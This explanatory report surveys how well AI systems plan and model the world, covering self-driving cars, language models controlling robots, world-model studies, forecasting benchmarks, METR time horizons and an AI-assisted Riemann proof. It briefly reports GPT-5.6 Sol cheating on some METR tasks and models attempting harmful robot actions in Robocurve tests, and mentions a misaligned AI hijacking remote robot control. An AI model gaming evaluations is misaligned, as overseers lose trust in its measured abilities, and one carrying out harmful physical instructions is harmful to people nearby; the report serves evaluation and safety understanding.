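A self-driving car of this kind tracks the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around it and predicts several paths each might take. It then compares possible paths for itself over the next few seconds, chooses one that is safe and makes progress, and repeats the process many times a second. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van, with an 80% chance of stopping behind it and a 20% chance of swinging out into the road. Overtaking her now would save three seconds but carry a 20% chance of having to brake hard, so the car waits.

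A self-driving car's predictions for different road users have to be consistent with one another, because road users respond to each other. If the car edges forward to merge, the driver behind may let it in. In 2023, Waymo researchers described MotionLM, a predictor that generates the paths of several road users together, one step at a time, much as a language model generates words.

Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with the records of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. That distance is too short for a useful comparison of deaths alone, since American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The human records also include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The results are good evidence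 that the cars are safer than ordinary drivers in those cities, but superhuman driving would mean being safer than the best drivers, which is harder to show.

Unusual situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that a rush of these requests had created a backlog.

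Waymo's planning skill has stayed in one domain for several reasons. A car has only a few actions to choose from (steering, accelerating and braking), plans in detail only a few seconds ahead, and gets its route from navigation software. It also tries to avoid touching anything, whereas most household chores require touching things in the right way. A model that predicts when a pedestrian will step off the kerb therefore contains little that would help a robot peel a carrot. Rivière and Denain add that simulations match reality better for navigation than for contact, so developers can do more of the practice for navigation on computers.

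### Language models at the controls

Language models, by contrast, know something about almost every task but have no training in moving a body. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested how well language models could control robots, mostly in simulation, and compared four kinds of control.

| Kind of control | What the language model does | Examples of results |
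|---|---|---|
| Direct | Chooses each small movement or motor force | Completed 0–5.5% of kitchen tasks with a robotic arm |
| Programming | Writes code that controls the robot | The best models balanced a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds |
| Training | Designs and runs the training of a new controller | Usually worse than programming on simple tasks |
| Supervision | Gives commands to a controller that somebody has already trained | Far better than direct control on the same kitchen tasks |

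Direct control was difficult partly because language models are slow. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only one every few seconds. The researchers paused the simulation while the models worked, so the results show what faster versions might achieve. Even with the pauses, no model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

In the supervised kitchen tests, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model did worse this way than MolmoAct did alone, because it overruled good proposals. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, some language models succeeded occasionally, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant share.

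Many failures came from spatial errors. Berman and colleagues asked several models to steer a real four-legged robot once around an office corridor, and all of them failed. Some turned too early, and others overshot a corner and went back the way they had come. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small trash can was safely to the left, although it was directly in front of the robot. The robot caught a leg in the can and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot towards a glass door that reflected its target.

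These failures give some support to the idea that text and pictures don't teach a system enough about space. But simple tools solved part of the problem. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview a cursor that it could place on an object to read the object's name and distance, its success rate on a set of kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A compass helped every model navigate. It shouldn't have made so much difference if a lack of bodily experience were the whole problem.

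One test isolated planning. Each model received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write out every command in advance, with no camera and no chance to correct mistakes. Most models struggled at first and improved with practice, and Mythos Preview did well after a single example. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues concluded that the models were learning particular sequences and were not yet general planners, at least for this kind of movement.

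Newer models are better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and within weeks an OpenAI employee had used it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robotic arm, according to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The painting took five attempts. In tests described in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. When it controlled a four-legged robot's legs directly, the robot kept going for about five seconds. In a separate experiment, a researcher showed Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and it completed the task with a robotic arm on the first try. This is close to the kind of instruction that Paxton considers ideal.

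*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of using Astra to control a two-armed robot. When Astra worked from camera images and chose the movements itself, it succeeded in 90% of trials on a test of selecting the right object, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements with text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of trials on an easier test. Each trial of the first method cost about $5, which would be expensive for a task like moving a cup. Toropov works for Toloka, a company that sells AI data and evaluation services, so independent results would be useful. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) could provide them, with a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and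 then faces ten new scenes, so the benchmark also tests how well models apply what they learned to new situations.

### Will robots lead or inherit their plans?

On current evidence, robots will probably get long-range planning from language models. Rivière and Denain report that Figure has connected OpenAI's models to its robots to help the robots track their progress through a task, and that Elon Musk expects Grok to coordinate the work of Tesla's humanoid robots. A household robot built this way would work much like Berman and colleagues' supervised arm. The language model would plan to have the sheets washed before the guests arrive, and a trained controller would strip the bed.

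Robot developers have good commercial reasons to accept this arrangement. Planning a dinner from a recipe, a guest list and the contents of a fridge requires general knowledge that language models already have and that a robotics company would need years to collect through robots. The company's own data are valuable for tasks that language models do badly, such as gripping a wet plate.

Figure's previous model began as a vision-language model that had already learned from images and text, but Helix 2.5 started from random numbers and learned from recordings of human activity. This suggests that robots may not need a language model's knowledge to move well, and that control of movement may develop separately from language models. But the model had training data for each of the three chores in the trial, and the robots didn't have to decide what to do, so robots could still get their plans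 from language models.

Robots are more likely to lead at planning that happens too fast for a language model or depends heavily on physical contact. Waymo's cars can't wait several seconds for advice about a cyclist. A robot that catches a falling glass or supports a patient who is losing her balance will also need to make its own predictions about the next second or two. Robots could become better than people at such tasks while relying on a language model to plan the day.

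Two findings would make it more likely that robots will lead in general. The first is that a robot that had never learned from text could cook an unfamiliar meal after a few demonstrations. Rivière and Denain set almost the same test, and no robot had attempted it by February 2026. The second is that training on robots' experience made language models much better at planning tasks unrelated to robots. That would support the claim that acting in the physical world teaches something general. Neither Figure's trial nor the studies of language models controlling robots tested for this improvement.

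### Safety priorities if robots lead

Physical testing would be the most urgent priority, because a robot can injure someone the first time it makes a mistake. It would also be slow. If a robot completes n tasks without hurting anyone, its true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 420 trials without an injury, the same number as in Figure's test, the rate could still be 0.7%. At that rate, a household that gave the robot three chores a day would average about eight injuries a year. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million trials without an injury. Testers therefore need to stage dangerous situations rather than just wait for accidents, with dummies in place of people, and use simulation to decide which situations to stage.

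They also need to test whether a robot will follow harmful instructions. 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026) reports that an evaluation group called Robocurve did this in September 2026 with a real two-armed robot. The group gave each model five harmful instructions, including stabbing a baby doll and putting a can of compressed air on a stove, and ran 20 trials of each. GPT-6 Astra attempted the action in 97% of trials and succeeded about 60% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 20% of trials and completed the action in 34%. MolmoAct2, a VLA, never refused but completed the action in only 6% of trials.

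The VLA was the least dangerous of the three only because it was the least capable, and that protection will disappear as robots improve. The language models might have refused more often if someone had described the same acts in a conversation, so developers shouldn't assume that training to refuse in text carries over to movement. Evaluators should also test each model with the controllers and tools it will be used with, because Berman and colleagues found that these made a very large difference, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

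Limits on remote control would come next. Many robots need remote help. Loki Robotics, whose robots clean campuses and offices, told Rivière and Denain that people had to take over in many unusual cases. The connection used for that help could also let a thief, a hostile government or a misaligned AI system move a robot around someone's home. Manufacturers could limit how many robots one account can command at once and require someone in the building to approve risky actions. They should also build speed and force limits into the robot itself, along with a stop button that works without a network and that no remote command can override. The backlog at Waymo shows that remote staff are a poor safeguard when thousands of machines need help at the same time, so a robot also needs a way to wait safely for help.

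People would have more time to respond to robots than to software, which a company can copy in seconds. Figure says it has built more than 350 of its latest robots and can now produce one an hour, according to 极客公园. At that rate, building a million robots would take 114 years, or about seven if production doubled every year. Batteries, repairs and the cost of each machine would slow the spread further, and regulators could use the time to collect accident data from the first few thousand homes.

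But this delay applies only to building new machines. Amazon already has more than a million warehouse robots, most with limited autonomy. A software update could make many robots more capable overnight if their hardware allowed it, so regulators should treat a major update as a new product. A company could first install it on a small share of its robots, compare their accidents with those of the rest, and extend it only if the results were good.

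## Whether language models contain a model of the world

If robots take their long-range plans from language models, the quality of those plans depends on how well the models predict the world. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, without explicitly training it to model the world. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the model learns about the things the text describes or only about the text itself.

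Suppose a story reads, "Maya put her keys in her coat pocket and lent the coat to Sam. The keys are now with". The next word is "Sam". A network could predict it by tracking where the keys are, or by a shortcut such as repeating the last name mentioned. If Maya takes the keys out before she lends the coat, the shortcut fails but tracking still works. Training on enough varied stories should therefore favour tracking. But if most stories are simple, shortcuts are almost as accurate, so training does little to replace them.

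Researchers have found some networks that seem to track the situation the text describes and others that seem to rely on shortcuts. Much of the clearest evidence comes from small artificial worlds, where the researchers know the right answer.

### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the same type as GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, represented by arbitrary symbols. The network never received the rules, a picture of the board or any information about which squares are neighbours. In new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only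 0.01% of the time.

The network had not simply memorised games. When the researchers removed every training game that began with one opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes between input and output. They recorded these numbers after each move and trained the probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. On positions not used in training, the best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when the network was untrained, so most of the information came from what the network had learned.

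A probe shows that information is present, but the network might not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one square had changed. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network had never trained on games that led to those boards, so it was apparently using its internal board to work out the legal moves.

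*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's internal numbers, can read those labels. Li and colleagues had used linear probes to look for black and white discs. Because those probes misjudged more than 20% of squares, Li and colleagues wrongly concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes can read the player and opponent labels even in a network with a single layer.

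*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the Othello network as compelling evidence that a language model can update an internal picture of a changing situation. But Othello is a favourable case, because it has only 64 squares, fixed rules and a practically unlimited supply of training games.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

Legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. Players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because the columns are rarely full.

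For a more realistic test, they trained networks on directions for trips between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest when street lengths were varied at random to imitate traffic, and a third from routes that wandered at random. All three were very good at finding valid routes for new pairs of intersections, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

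The researchers then tested whether the networks had a coherent map. Two routes to the same intersection should allow the same turns afterwards, so they checked whether each network treated both routes alike. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Score for treating the same place alike (best = 1) | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | Valid trips, 10% chance |
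|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with varying street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Even the third network's map was poor. When Vafa and colleagues drew the streets that its routes implied, some ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers. Occasional errors could not explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to routes from the true map produced a much more accurate map.

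A probe could identify the current intersection from each network's internal activity more than 90% of the time. A probe can therefore succeed even when a network's map is incoherent, which makes the editing test the stronger part of the Othello study. Vafa and colleagues also retested two of Li and colleagues' networks. The one trained on random games did well and kept playing legally when forced to make different moves. The other, trained on roughly 110,000 championship games, failed immediately.

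In both experiments, the network with the better model had learned from random behaviour. It had also seen far more examples, so variety may not fully explain why its model was better. But the second taxi network had ten times as many examples as the first and did no better, which suggests that quantity alone isn't enough. Ordinary text is probably more like the sensible routes, since people seldom write down the results of pointless actions. An agent that acts for itself gets into situations that nobody would have chosen, and can learn what happens next.

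Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in general language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues were complete. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current models.

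### Orbits and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns this law. They trained it on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

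They then gave the network a new task with the same physics, predicting the force on each planet. After further training on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test, the researchers looked for the formula that best fitted the network's predicted forces. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some left out distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

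Vafa and colleagues found a likely explanation when they retrained an Othello network to reconstruct the whole board. Its boards often contained mistakes but still implied the right set of legal moves. The network had apparently learned little more about the board than it needed to predict the next move.

They also ran a small test on three general models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, but was not told that these were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other moments were poor. But recognising gravity in unlabelled numbers is harder than applying Newton's law on request, and the test covered only five solar systems.

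Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found two reasons why the orbit network failed. One was how it received positions. The 2025 study had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, which taught the network to recover from its own errors. Its predictions improved, but it still did not represent forces accurately. Its internal activity instead contained the dimensions of each ellipse, as if it were fitting Kepler's curve to the past positions and continuing along it.

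The other reason was that the network could see too much of the past. Under Newton's laws, two positions are enough to calculate the next one:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a(r_t)\,\Delta t^2.$$

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the planet's position at step t, Δt is the time between steps, and a is the acceleration caused by gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them, but one given only two has to compute the acceleration. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions, a linear probe could recover the force almost perfectly.

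So this type of network can learn Newton's description, but the network that fitted ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions because noise affected it less. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would therefore favour the ellipses, even though Newton's law would be more useful for new problems. Liu and colleagues also knew in advance that two positions were enough. Nobody knows which inputs would be enough to predict how a company will react to a new manager.

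### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent able to reach many goals over many steps must have learned a world model, which can be worked out from its choices. Their theorem assumes that the world is finite, that its rules don't change, and that the agent sees all of it. At least two actions must be available, every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must always respond in the same way to the same history and goal. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

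*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the proof that is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, and the robot will push it ten times. The robot has to choose between two goals, exactly six openings or exactly seven, and its first action shows which it has chosen. The chances are 20% and 27%, so a perfect agent chooses seven. If the choice is between seven and eight, it chooses seven again, because the chance of exactly eight openings is 23%. Those two choices show that the door opens between 64% and 73% of the time, even though the robot never states a probability. With 100 pushes, the same method would narrow the range to 69.3–70.3%.

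For an imperfect agent, Lu and colleagues proved that the error in a probability P is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P),$$

where n is the maximum number of sub-goals and δ, which must be below one half, is the fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible. If the robot's success rate on these goals is within 5% of the best possible, the estimate for the door is off by at most about 6 percentage points. This bound shrinks faster with n than the original one from Richens and colleagues, and it requires competence only on goals that test the probability in question.

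That is a more realistic requirement, because Lu and colleagues also proved that, for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent that decides from the current state and goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. An agent that shops online may have an accurate model of logging in and paying but a poor one of the rest of the site. But their method for checking a probability needs the true value as an input, so it can't verify an agent's predictions about a step that the testers don't understand.

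The original bound also allows large relative errors about rare events. Even a flawless agent that handles 51 sub-goals could be off by 0.6 percentage points about an event that happens 0.1% of the time, so it might treat the event as impossible or as seven times more likely than it is. This matters for safety because many of the worst accidents are rare.

The theorem is consistent with the taxi results. It assumes broad competence, which the networks trained on shortest routes lacked, since a few detours were enough to make them fail. But the theorem does not cover agents that look only one step ahead. It also gives no reason to expect one architecture to model the world before another, because a recommender or robot that could reach enough goals would need a world model just as a language-model agent would.

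### Forecasting real events

Most of the real world lacks the known rules of an artificial one. A more direct test is to ask a language model about events that have not happened yet, since it can't have read the answers. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this continually. It generates questions from prediction markets and regularly updated data such as share prices, collects probabilities from models and people, and scores them once the outcomes are known.

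It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2.$$

N is the number of questions, p<sub>i</sub> is the probability given to event i, and o<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

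Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, set the human standard. In October 2025, the institute put their score at 0.081 and that of the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty (lower is better). It projected that models would catch up in late 2026, with a likely range from December 2025 to January 2028. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the gap may already have closed.

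Forecasting covers far more of the world than Othello or orbits do. But a model can forecast well by repeating a market price or by learning how often similar events occur, without learning what causes them. Planning also requires predictions about actions that nobody ends up taking. If a central bank raises interest rates, we can check a forecast of inflation after the increase, but not a forecast of what inflation would have been without it.

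### The grounding dispute

Some sceptics think text is the wrong place to start. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that people first learn a model of the world by acting in it and that language then builds on this model. Current AI mostly learns from text first, with other kinds of data added later. They point out that carrying out a request to pass a fragile cup carefully requires knowing whether the cup is within reach, how to grip it and how other people would feel if it broke.

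Pezzulo and colleagues conclude, partly from brain research, that skills such as reasoning and planning develop from systems that first served movement and perception. Some cells in a rat's brain fire when the rat is in a particular place, and others fire at locations that form a regular grid. Together these cells act as a map. The grid activity can appear before an animal has explored anywhere, and movement then aligns it with the surroundings. The same circuits may support abstract thought. When people compared fictional characters by competence and popularity, their brain activity showed a similar grid-like pattern.

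This is good evidence about how people acquire a world model, but it doesn't rule out other ways of acquiring one. Writers have seen and touched the things they describe, so some of the structure of those things ends up in their writing. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which a language model's internal representation of colours had a geometry related to that of a standard colour chart.

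Besides text, leading models now train on images, which connect words to what things look like, and agents that use tools can learn from the results of their actions. Pezzulo and colleagues object that models usually spend much less time learning from their actions than they first spend learning passively from data that people chose. Yann LeCun proposes that AI systems learn mainly from video instead.

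If the lack of grounding were a serious handicap, language models should do badly on questions about everyday situations. SimpleBench has more than 200 such questions in text, about space, time and social life, along with some trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The site has since crossed out its claim that people outperform every model tested. In text, at least, the handicap is now small or absent.

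### Humanity's First Exam

The gap is much clearer in vision. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answers them repeatedly, because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time.

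In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that the five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols.

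The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing its 2,876 visual questions because people find them easy, regardless of how models perform, and it still found consistent weaknesses. The exam's share of visual errors also depends on how many of its questions include pictures.

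*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reports the most extreme results. Its 85 questions require a viewer to look over many parts of an image in turn, for example to count the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Newer models may do better, but the gap supports part of the sceptics' case, because active perception is one of the abilities that Pezzulo and colleagues trace to acting in the world.

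These tests measure whether a model can tell what is in front of it, not whether it can predict what will happen next. A model that miscounts the mugs may still predict correctly that the coffee will go cold. But a planner needs both abilities. If an agent reads each image correctly 98% of the time and a task depends on 50 images, it will read all 50 correctly only about 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and it never corrects them. An agent that works in text and code can avoid most of this problem, but a robot can't.

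## How well language-model agents plan

A language-model agent is a large language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and reading the results. Agents can now finish some jobs that would take a skilled person days, but they still fail at others that look easier.

### How an agent plans

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to find out why its website charges some customers twice. Software around the model, called a scaffold, lets it use tools, for example to search files and run programs. The model first writes that customers might be clicking the pay button twice, or the payment company might be confirming each order twice. The second explanation is quicker to test, so the model searches the payment records, reads the result and reasons again. It repeats this until it has found the fault, fixed it and checked the fix.

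A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, which isn't enough for a hard choice. Written reasoning helps because whatever the model writes becomes input for the next step. The model can also write predictions about its actions. If it writes "if I delete this table, the invoices will lose their addresses", it has compared deleting the table with keeping it.

Reinforcement learning teaches the model which kinds of reasoning lead to success. Developers choose tasks that a program can check, such as a bug with a set of tests or a maths problem with a known answer, and let the model try each one many times. One common method scores attempt i by

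$$A_i = r_i - \bar r,$$

where r<sub>i</sub> is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward for all attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely, including useful habits such as checking a result or going back after a dead end. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that are hard for the model but not hopeless.

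Several agents can also work on the same job. Either one agent divides the work among the others and combines the results, or each agent attempts the whole job separately. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct solution. Unless a test can reliably recognise a correct solution, somebody still has to pick it out of the ten. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI often run several agents at once. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

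### A plan inside the network

A model might write out a plan and then act for other reasons, so a written plan alone is imperfect evidence of planning. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) looked for plans in the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line that ended in "rabbit".

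The researchers next changed the model's internal activity, much as Li and colleagues had done with the Othello network. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", even though that spoiled the rhyme. So the model had chosen the last word first and then picked words that led to it, although its initial training had only taught it to predict the next token. This is real planning, but it covers fewer than ten words, and human poets also plan this way.

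### METR's measure of task length

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks. It explains how the measure works in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has to estimate the time.
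2. Each AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task.

The curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}.$$

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the agent's "50% time horizon", and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical agent with h = 8 hours and k = 1 would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

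The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. On tasks they complete, agents are usually several times faster than people. These people are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, but they are new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, since someone who knew the project would often finish sooner.

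When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, considered the forecast much too low.

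But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model succeeded at most of the tasks and few were long enough to show its limits. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR has to pay experts to spend days on each one. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours (METR, 2026).

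In June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

In November, METR published a new set of tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold each year, compared with about threefold at the older rate. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the comparison with people is less direct than it was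 in 2025.

Two reanalyses of METR's earlier data suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could still be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 40 hours could mean anything from 17 to 92. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, because tasks that some people fail are harder than the times from successful attempts suggest.

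Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a steady doubling time can hide changes in how fast models are improving.

### Planning puzzles, then and now

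Planning researchers have long used a puzzle called Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. If block A is on block B and the goal is B on A, the hand must first put A on the table. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam and colleagues gave such puzzles to 50 people, and 78% found a plan that worked. GPT-4 later solved only about a third of a larger set.

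The sceptics' best evidence was that GPT-4 solved almost none of the puzzles when the actions were given meaningless names but the rules stayed the same. It had probably been relying on familiar wording. But in 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati's *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering. The model solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones.

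In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp reported that GPT-5 solved about as many harder puzzles as LAMA, a conventional planning program. Disguising the puzzles still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than it lowered the scores of older models. LAMA is a tougher standard than the 50 volunteers because it searches through possible plans systematically and can handle puzzles too long for most people to do by hand.

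These puzzles no longer show a general inability to plan. But they supply every rule and fact in advance, and much of the work in an ordinary job is finding out what the rules are. So Epoch AI has also tried new models on its own work. It did this in November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which reported that the two models were roughly tied on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks. The index compares models with one another, so a tie at the top doesn't show how close either model is to matching Epoch's staff.

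### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that implies a tight limit on how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a simple estimate. Mathematicians tried to prove it for more than 160 years. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof discovered with Claude on 20 November 2026.

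The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Few people had expected it so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

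AI made rapid progress in mathematics over six months. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Williams describes as the first somewhat famous problem to be solved this way. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

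MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how the mathematician Alpöge and Claude together proved a conjecture that had been unproved since Riemann posed it. By Alpöge's own account, he chose the direction of the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made an important suggestion late in the work. The long-range plan was therefore at least partly human. Experts are still checking a 900-page draft proof that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, wrote without AI in the meantime. If it is correct, a person working without AI reached the same goal at about the same time.

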